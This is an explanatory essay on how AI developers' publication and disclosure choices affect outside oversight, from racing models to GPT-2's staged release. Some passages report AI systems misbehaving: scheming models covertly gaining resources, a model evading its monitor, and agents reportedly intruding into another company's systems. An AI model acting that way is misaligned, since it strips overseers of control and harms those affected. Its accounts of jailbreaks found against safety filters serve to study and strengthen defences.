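# Open publication of general-intelligence research and its effect on oversight of frontier AI systems

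## What is published, and who uses it to oversee AI

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence publish some of what they learn and keep the rest private. The published material includes research papers, downloadable models, test results and accident reports. Regulators, outside researchers and the public rely on it for much of what they know about the most capable systems, so a company's choice of what to publish partly determines who can check its work.

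In September 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public, according to Curi (2026) in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. But the Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that the laboratory was delaying some of its own papers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on publishing some generative-AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

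The two policies don't strictly conflict, since a paper on how to train a better model might reveal a lot to competitors, while an essay on economic policy for AGI reveals nothing useful to them. But the essay is little help to a regulator who wants to know what Google's newest model can do, and the training paper may not be much help either.

AI laboratories used to publish nearly everything. In 2017 Google researchers described the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most of today's language models, in a publicly available paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures from the research firm Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted. Publication became more selective after language models became products. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," a researcher told the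 Financial Times, as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes the same shift across the industry as slowing the exchange of ideas between laboratories. Laboratories still publish some research. In April 2025, for example, DeepMind released a paper urging long-term planning for AGI safety, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025).

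### AGI, frontier systems and two kinds of oversight

AGI usually means an AI system able to do the full range of cognitive tasks that people do. Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026) notes that the industry has no single accepted definition. Axios describes AGI as better-than-human AI. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), the institute's launch essay defines AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Shane Legg, one of the institute's directors, thinks it is premature to say that anyone has achieved this.

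This disagreement matters less for oversight than one might expect, because a regulator has to deal with the systems that exist. A *frontier system* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not it has been released. Unreleased models matter because developers use their best models internally before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them.

"Oversight" is the word that causes more confusion, since AI researchers and policy people use it for different things.

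- *Institutional oversight* is the ability of people outside the developer to learn what a system can do and to constrain its development or use. A court, a safety institute and a journalist can all contribute to it.
- *Technical oversight* is people or tools observing a model while it runs, and correcting what it does. One example is reading the model's chain of thought, the text that it writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, want developers to keep that text readable so that they can monitor it for scheming and deception.

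A company can have excellent technical oversight without any institutional oversight if its monitors catch everything but nobody outside can tell. Institutional oversight can also be strong where technical oversight is weak, as when a regulator knows precisely how bad a company's monitors are. An outsider who checks a company's claim about its monitoring is providing institutional oversight of technical oversight. For example, in November 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, began a project inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out questions including whether the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion would be detectable.

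### Four things a developer can publish

Developers may publish methods for making models more capable, model weights, safety findings, or facts about a particular system or company, and these have different users.

Capability methods include network designs, training procedures and ways of preparing data. Rival firms benefit most from them, as OpenAI did from the Transformer, and academics can try them out on smaller models. Regulators and evaluators benefit less directly. They get a sense of what will soon be possible and how many firms will be able to do it, but they don't learn how any given model turned out. Someone with harmful aims would still need chips, data and staff to use these methods, which probably rules out most individuals but not a government.

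Weights are the numbers that training produces. A model has *open weights* when anyone can download them and run the model. Academics and evaluators can then look inside the model, retrain it, and test it repeatedly without asking permission. Rival firms can build products on it. But people can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and neither the developer nor a regulator can recall copies once they have spread. Evaluators might also want more than the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how third parties could assess AI companies, also lists training data, source code, documentation and logs among the material that high-stakes questions may require.

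It is mostly good when rivals copy safety findings, meaning work on detecting, explaining or preventing harmful behaviour. If one firm discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, everyone who uses the method would benefit from knowing. Academics can test whether the result holds elsewhere, evaluators can add it to their tests, and regulators learn what to ask. Publishing is riskier when attackers can use a finding as instructions. A detailed account of how to get round a safeguard helps them until developers repair it, and some weaknesses have no quick repair. Safety findings can also embarrass the company that made them or reveal a commercially valuable technique.

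Institutional oversight most needs facts about particular systems and companies. These include a model's scores on tests for dangerous abilities, the safeguards actually in use, the incidents the company has had, and how much of its own research it has handed over to AI. Developers usually put the facts about a model in a document called a system card or model card. Regulators can compare such facts with legal duties or the company's earlier promises, and evaluators and academics can look for gaps in the tests. Rivals and attackers also read these documents. Rivals might learn how much computing power a training run took, and attackers might learn which safeguard is weak.

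A paper can contain both general research and information about a particular product. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's. Losing the product information may matter more to a regulator, since a university could in principle redo the general research.

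### From a paper to a decision

Publication helps institutional oversight only if someone uses what is published. Suppose a developer publishes a paper about a monitor, a second AI model that reads chains of thought and flags signs of sabotage. The paper reports that the monitor catches 95% of planted attempts. A university group rebuilds the monitor from the paper, tests it on an open-weight model, and finds that it catches 60%. (Both figures are invented.) Once the group publishes its result, a regulator can ask the developer for the monitor's catch rate on the model it sells, and a rival firm that was about to rely on the same monitor can add another safeguard.

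For this to work, the paper must contain enough detail for outside researchers to rebuild the monitor. The university group needs a suitable model, computing power and a reason to spend months reproducing someone else's result. The regulator needs the legal power to ask the question and staff who can judge the answer.

The closest real example is a published review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It covers a section of the Risk Report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in February 2026. The section assesses the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automated research and development. In an updated review, METR (2026) said that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update anticipated, and promised a further review if the revision contained anything that materially changed its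 opinions. The developer itself, not a regulator or a rival, was therefore expected to act on the review. METR also needed a good deal of private information in addition to the published text. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a version of the report with five passages that the public one omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

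Companies sometimes publish safety reports late. In August 2025, Fortune reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over a delayed safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Delay matters more in AI than in most sciences because the models change so fast. Anthropic published one risk report in February 2026 and another in August, so a paper held back for six months can describe a system that is no longer at the frontier. Selective publication is harder to notice than delay, because outsiders cannot tell how many unflattering papers a company has withheld.

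Even when a result is published, others may be unable to test it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded developers' safety policies, gave one policy 90% for its commitment to share evaluation results with the public, the government and the company's own governing bodies. The same policy got 50% for replication because it did not require third-party replication.

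Tests that do go ahead can miss dangerous abilities that a model has. Outside evaluators often work through black-box access, which means they send the model questions and see its answers, as a customer would. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that limited access, information and time make these misses, called false negatives, more likely. A false negative is arguably worse for oversight than no test, because it gives a regulator a reason to stop looking.

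California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited OpenAI agents' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face and called it one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit is a forceful form of institutional oversight, but it came after the kind of incidents that a working path from research to regulation should prevent. Rival firms can act sooner than a state can, but they choose which lesson to take from published research. The same paper may persuade one company to add a safeguard and another to copy the training method.

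### Private access as an alternative to publication

A developer can show a few trusted outsiders information that would help attackers or competitors if it were published. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it uses independent evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable, but some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see the information and tell the public what they conclude from it.

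Outside evaluators can get access that goes far beyond what developers publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside those companies. Under a later arrangement with Anthropic, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

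Keeping tests private can also prevent laboratories from tailoring their models to them. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has proposed a US-led standards body that would eventually run undisclosed tests for this reason.

The weakness of private access is that the developer has to agree to it. The developer chooses who gets access and for how long, whereas anyone can criticize a published paper, even ten years later. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that access remains at the developer's discretion, and adds that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessments without naming the third parties, so readers can't judge how independent they were. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also lists drawbacks for the developer, namely the strain on staff and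 a small risk that proprietary information leaks.

OpenAI's programme shows how much outside oversight depends on the terms of access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good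 Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that the programme existed but thought it fell short of Altman's promise, which seems right on the published terms. He also noted that Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that may well improve technical oversight but does much less for anyone outside the company.

Private access can't fully replace publication. What an evaluator learns in confidence may change the developer's mind, but legislators and voters can use it only if the evaluator is allowed to disclose it. NDTV, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Under the terms Anthropic eventually announced, evaluators in the lowest of three access tiers need its approval to publish, while METR, in the highest, does not. Apollo's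 terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell the public that it declined and how this limits the conclusions.

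## The arguments that openness helps or harms oversight

Much of the argument about openness goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, mostly used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought this was good in the short run because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He was less sure about the somewhat longer run, since a firm that can't profit from its ideas may spend less on developing them. He still guessed that a company that voluntarily became a little more open would speed up progress and do some good on balance.

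Bostrom asked how openness affects two problems in the long run. The control problem is how to build very advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever holds such AI uses it for the common good. Openness might speed up AI development, make the race between developers closer, or involve more outsiders. Bostrom expected only a modest effect on speed, so most of the disagreement is about racing and outsiders.

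### Outsiders find errors, and safety methods spread

The most familiar argument for openness has three premises.

1. Developers fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because a model that can't do its job fails in plain sight, while an unsafe model may behave well for months.
2. Outsiders are less prone to this bias.
3. Outsiders can only check what they can see.

If all three are true, openness should help safety work more than it helps capability work.

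Outsiders who can see a system can also make it more powerful, so openness might speed up safety and capability research equally. Bostrom replies to this objection that the bias about safety would still favor openness. He also suggests that outsiders have relatively more reason than insiders to work on safety, since safety benefits everyone and insiders stand to profit from capability. The opposite applies to an unusually altruistic developer, because outsiders might dilute its focus on safety. But he notes that most groups will probably regard themselves as unusually altruistic whether or not they are.

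There is now some evidence that outsiders find vulnerabilities that insiders miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Testers from the British and American government institutes also examined non-public versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block harmful requests. They found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies strengthened the filters as a result.

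This is good evidence for letting outsiders test AI systems, but weaker evidence for publication, because in both cases the developer gave the testers private access. Advocates of publication have to argue that a few invited testers aren't enough. That's plausible, since nobody else can tell what the invited testers missed, but these examples don't establish it.

A second argument for openness is that developers should publish their safety methods so rivals can copy them, because an accident at one company could hurt people everywhere. Bostrom called this kind of openness unambiguously good, at least if it doesn't lead to too much openness of other kinds.

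Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge, for example by studying a detector's design to avoid detection. They cite Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built to generate fake news so that they could study how to detect it. When the researchers used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A language model could similarly use a paper about its monitor to evade monitoring.

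The best reply is to publish the method and withhold the settings. Other companies need to know that a certain kind of monitor works and how to build one, but not which behaviours a particular company's monitor ignores. This seems right to regulators and to developers who copy others' work for most safety research, although it won't help where an attacker can learn what to do from the method itself.

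### When publication helps attackers

The argument from misuse is that publication gives some people who would do harm with AI the knowledge to do it. If defenders can't make equally good use of that knowledge, publication increases harm. Publication also makes institutional oversight harder, because a regulator who could have watched a few companies now has to worry about everyone with enough computers to apply the result.

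Shevlane and Dafoe set out when defenders can use published research as well as attackers can. For both groups, they ask whether the group would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether it has the skill and resources to apply it. For defenders, they also ask how many people would start working on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how much it would cost to spread.

Publication matters most to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use the research but not to have done it themselves. The zone depends on what the developer releases. A new scientific insight mainly helps highly skilled groups that couldn't quite have reached it alone. Code helps less skilled groups, since skilled ones could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

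Shevlane and Dafoe reject researchers' common defence of a risky paper, that another group would publish it soon. If every group reasons that way, every group publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think a researcher should ask, "Which decision would I want the whole field to make?"

When AI researchers began to argue in 2019 about whether to release text-generating models, they borrowed much of their reasoning from computer security, where people usually disclose software flaws after giving the vendor time to fix them. That practice makes sense for software because attackers could often have found the flaw themselves, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it to everyone. Disclosure can help defenders less in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix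 was to replace the lock systems by hand. Publishing a design for enriching uranium helps bomb-makers a great deal but teaches people building shelters almost nothing.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the weaknesses AI exploits are often hard to fix, as flaws in physical locks are. AI can imitate people, so it can exploit ordinary social habits that nobody knows how to patch. For example, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's useful habit of recognising each other by voice. A detector for fake voices might work in a laboratory, but using it could mean monitoring calls and wrongly flagging real ones. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

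They explicitly limit this conclusion to deliberate misuse. It leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and public control over science, any of which might outweigh the harm. Their examples are also mainly about deception. When attackers use AI to break into software, defenders can again respond with a patch, so the comparison with computer security fits better, at least if defenders can patch flaws as fast as attackers can find them. But their worry still looks sound for a model's weights or a new attack method.

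The argument from misuse is stronger because publication can't be undone. A developer can publish a withheld result later, but it can't withdraw a published one after discovering a danger. A developer that doesn't know which choice it will regret should therefore wait. Bostrom makes this point in a note, saying that starting out open may have an important opportunity cost if closed projects can open up more easily than open ones can close.

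But waiting can also do irreversible harm. If outsiders would have found a flaw in a model that a company uses every day, the company can't undo the damage from the months when they couldn't examine it. Bostrom also argues that a project could benefit from openness early and close later, because most of what it publishes long before advanced AI arrives will have spread anyway by the time it matters.

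The industry's move away from publishing everything looks rather like this strategy of closing later, though commercial motives are enough to explain it. Bostrom noted that if a company can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. The strategy also depends on companies choosing the right moment to close, and they have their own reasons for closing.

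Being able to delay publication is most useful for model weights and least useful for facts about a particular system, such as test scores. Like weights, test scores stay public forever once published, but they go out of date when the next model arrives.

### Who would hold the power

Another argument for openness is that it makes a small group less likely to end up in control. Very advanced AI could make whoever has it extremely powerful, but it's harder for one developer to get far ahead if everyone has the same algorithms. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk saying in 2015, when OpenAI was founded on roughly this idea, that the best defence is "to empower as many people as possible to have AI." In *Clopen AI* (2016), an essay on which aspects of AI research should be open, Krakovna called the fear of concentrated power justified but noted that safety researchers disagreed about openness. Meta later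 made a similar argument for releasing its models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, as rating the near-term dangers of proprietary systems "considerably higher" than those of open-source misuse.

This matters for oversight because a government can't constrain a company that has become more powerful than the government. But publishing algorithms doesn't distribute chips, and a company with ten times the computing power can do more with the same paper. Bostrom thought that if hardware is the bottleneck, openness would shift influence towards people who already have money and computing power.

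If ideas are what limits progress, openness could instead help a small group win. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher has each idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a group of *n* researchers has each with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*). The group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to have all of them.

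Suppose *ry* is 0.1 and the group has ten members. The lone researcher then has about a 10% chance of finding each idea, and the group has about a 63% chance. If five ideas are necessary and everyone works in secret, the group is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed. If the first four ideas have been published and only one is missing, the group is only about 6.6 times as likely. Openness therefore reduces the big laboratories' advantage, but it also raises the chance that the decisive step happens somewhere regulators aren't monitoring. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. Frontier development now takes so much computing power that the lone researcher seems a less pressing concern than a second or third large company.

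Another objection is that more power centres aren't obviously better. If advanced AI makes some kind of attack much easier to carry out than to defend against, the chance that someone attacks grows with the number of people who can. A few developers might also agree on limits more easily than many would, though they might choose limits that suit themselves. People in AI policy weigh these arguments differently, depending on whether they are more afraid of a catastrophe that nobody chose or of a small group getting its way.

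### Governments can see what is coming

Governments need time to prepare for new AI abilities, and they can use that time only if they know what the best systems can do and what developers expect to build next. Openness about both helps them prepare and, if necessary, intervene. Bostrom thought it might even make nationalisation of the leading projects more likely, because a government would see when and where to step in. Publishing code could make nationalisation less likely by spreading the technology to more places than a government could take over.

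This argument's advantage over the others is that it doesn't require publishing any methods. A government can learn that a model does a week of engineering work on its own without learning how to train such a model. OpenAI's published scores on automating research are roughly this kind of disclosure.

Governments could get the same facts in confidence, but then the public couldn't tell whether a government had ignored a warning. The more serious objection to publication is that rivals also read published facts, and even a disclosure that contains no technical help could make them hurry. That possibility is the main reason to look closely at the models of racing.

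### Why openness might make developers race

If publishing methods helps rivals catch up, it takes away the leading developer's option to pause for safety work. Bostrom gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months to build and can't be started until the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a two-year lead could stop for six months and stay ahead, but a developer with a one-month lead would fall behind, possibly to someone less careful. Bostrom makes the same point about safety measures that slow a system down, and he considers these important negative effects of openness on the control problem.

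*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry mathematically. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That team's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

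Now suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team has two options.

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the second team expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and expects about *s* − Δ.

Overtaking isn't worth it as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, and safety can't go above 1. It therefore chooses

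*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and *e* = 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team has no reason to overtake in the second case, because it would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to do so. That outcome is worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader publishes its methods and the lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety halves in both cases.

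Publishing methods can also bring in new teams. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and a high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 and every capability public, the model's disaster risk is about 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the surprising result that information alone can raise the risk of disaster. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the risk is zero, 33% and 42% respectively. A strong team that knows only its own capability has less reason to cut corners, since it's probably ahead. If it can see that a rival is close behind, it cuts corners however strong it is.

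The result holds only for some parameter values, but where it holds, it seems to be a direct argument against publishing the facts that institutional oversight needs. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's, so openness about capabilities makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues mention that this can happen when enmity is low and skill matters little, but their abstract omits it. Bostrom also omits it in his later remark that, in this model, transparency about capabilities would in expectation make the race worse.

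The safest case in the model, in which teams do not know their own ability to build AI, is no longer available. That assumption was reasonable in 2013, when nobody knew how hard building AI would be. Companies now test their AI systems constantly, so the choice is between keeping that knowledge private and making it public, and in the model either can be safer.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show how much depends on luck. In the original model the highest score always wins. In theirs, a higher score only makes winning likelier, and a number *m*, which they call decisiveness, controls how much likelier. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

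e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* = 1 and a 77% chance when *m* = 6. In the limit of large *m*, the leader is certain to win and the formula min(1, Δ/*e*) applies again. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at *m* = 6. Below that, the benefit of learning that one is far ahead or far behind outweighs the danger of learning that one is close.

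They offer two historical examples in support. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built them in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four, so secrecy and bluffing had fed the race. In the other example, information sped up the race, because the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans, who were only months behind, that they had a close rival. These examples make both effects believable, but the researchers chose them to illustrate a model, so they can't be used to measure how common each effect is.

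It's hard to say how decisive the race for advanced AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Much frontier development fits that description, which weakens the case for having developers publish their capabilities. However, AI companies sell a series of products to many customers, and the second-placed company can still do very well, which should make each company less desperate to win.

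The original model also leaves out most of what oversight consists of. It has no regulators, lawsuits, or outsiders who might find a flaw. Its teams can't make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendly teams could agree to avoid the dangerous outcome, and that secrecy might hinder the trust this requires. It doesn't include verification either. If two companies promise to keep their safety at 0.8, each needs a way to check the other, which requires disclosure. The information that makes the race more dangerous in the model may therefore be information that companies need to stop racing.

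Later work on technology races has explored such bargains. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing under some conditions, so sharing knowledge can sometimes lower the risk. Sharing can also raise it. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, and publishing the leader's methods could let it catch up.

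These arguments leave a fairly strong case against publishing methods that would close the gap between leading developers, but a much weaker one against publishing facts about capability. The weaker case depends on how hostile the developers are and how much a small lead is worth.

### Secret, automated research

The older arguments mostly assume that the public will eventually see a developer's best system because the developer will want to sell it. This assumption has become less reliable as AI does more AI research.

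1. The most capable systems run inside the company first.
2. The better they are at AI research, the more a company gains by using them itself before rivals can.
3. Much of the scrutiny from customers, academics and regulators begins only at release.

Outsiders could therefore lose sight of AI just when it is improving fastest.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), describes two dangers of companies using AI in private. A company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, to do AI research or even safety research. The model could then gain access to more resources without anyone noticing. Alternatively, everything might work as the company intended, and the company might privately accumulate so much power that democratic institutions could no longer check it. Openness would help with both dangers,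 but even perfect monitoring by the company would not solve the second.

People within the AI industry share this concern with its critics. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic among its authors, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. An "intelligence explosion" is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI.

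It is less certain whether companies will keep their best models to themselves. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 AI researchers gave a clear answer on this question. Half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only four expected them to release such models publicly. The sample is small and measures only expectations. Some interviewees also gave good reasons to expect the opposite: companies need revenue, employees leak information, and the industry likes to boast. A company could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one internal.

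Partly for this reason, Charnock and colleagues consider any model that does privileged work inside the company that developed it, such as training new models or testing their safety, even if customers can buy the same model. Outsiders couldn't tell from a public release how much of the company's research the model was doing, or who was checking it.

They propose that developers disclose facts about these models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. The disclosures would include how long the model usually works without a human steering it, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to get the model to fool its monitors. Developers would also report scores on tests of AI research ability after each major internal update, or at least every 90 days.

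The racing argument is most awkward here, because if a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power from customers to internal research, rivals might feel compelled to do the same. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest publishing summaries, delaying some details, and giving sensitive figures such as computing power to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality. Stix and colleagues had similarly recommended giving selected staff and government agencies details of a system's abilities and safeguards before the company starts using the system.

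This is probably the best available compromise, because a regulator can act on a figure that rivals never see. But it relies heavily on the regulator, and the public would have only the summaries to judge whether the regulator was doing its job. The statement that a company uses AI "for coding and research assistance" would be true whether its staff review every change or almost none. The share of changes that a human reviews therefore seems worth publishing. It gives a rival little help in training a model, although a low figure would embarrass the company.

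## GPT-2's staged release and the publication norms that followed

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release it. AI researchers were used to downloading one another's models, so the decision set off a public argument about what laboratories should publish.

GPT-2 only predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages, and it could continue an opening sentence into a page or more of coherent prose. Researchers evaluate such models partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. GPT-2 scored 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The previous record was 99, and people score about 1 or 2. But OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

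### What OpenAI withheld

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that GPT-2 could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts and spam. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

OpenAI published most of the method for GPT-2 but withheld the weights. It acknowledged that a group with enough money and skill could still rebuild the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give researchers time to discuss what such models might do. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

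In May OpenAI adopted what it called a *staged release*: it would publish larger and larger versions, with time between them to watch for harm. The sizes below are in parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. (OpenAI's early announcements give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

| Month in 2019 | Model released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
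| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First report on the release, a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

The dataset OpenAI released in May 2019 contained about 250,000 samples for each model and sampling setting, so researchers could study the full model's output and train detectors on it without access to the model.

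### What the partners tested

Between releases, four academic partners studied the models OpenAI was still withholding. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first experiments, GPT-2 wrote continuations of a real New York Times article, and a person chose the most readable ones. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found such stories credible, compared with 83% for real articles.

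Those experiments simulated a propagandist with time to pick the best stories. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, describes a second study that simulated one who automates everything. OpenAI generated 300 stories from each of the three larger models, all starting from one sentence about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and used a program to remove advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

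One reader complained that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Several others suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written what they read. The study covered only one topic and didn't measure whether a story changed anyone's opinion.

OpenAI treated the small rise in ratings from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model, which was reasonable as far as it went. But ratings had risen more than three times as much between the 355-million-parameter and 774-million-parameter models. The study that measured this larger rise is dated October, two months after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can overlook how much risk has accumulated over several releases.

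The other main subject was detecting GPT-2's text. OpenAI's simplest detector, based on how often words and word pairs appeared, was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, since half of the test samples were machine-written. When GPT-2 selected each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, the detector's accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. A stronger detector, based on the language model RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest model's text.

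OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. A less accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections when machine-written text is rare. Suppose a website has a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 990 human ones.

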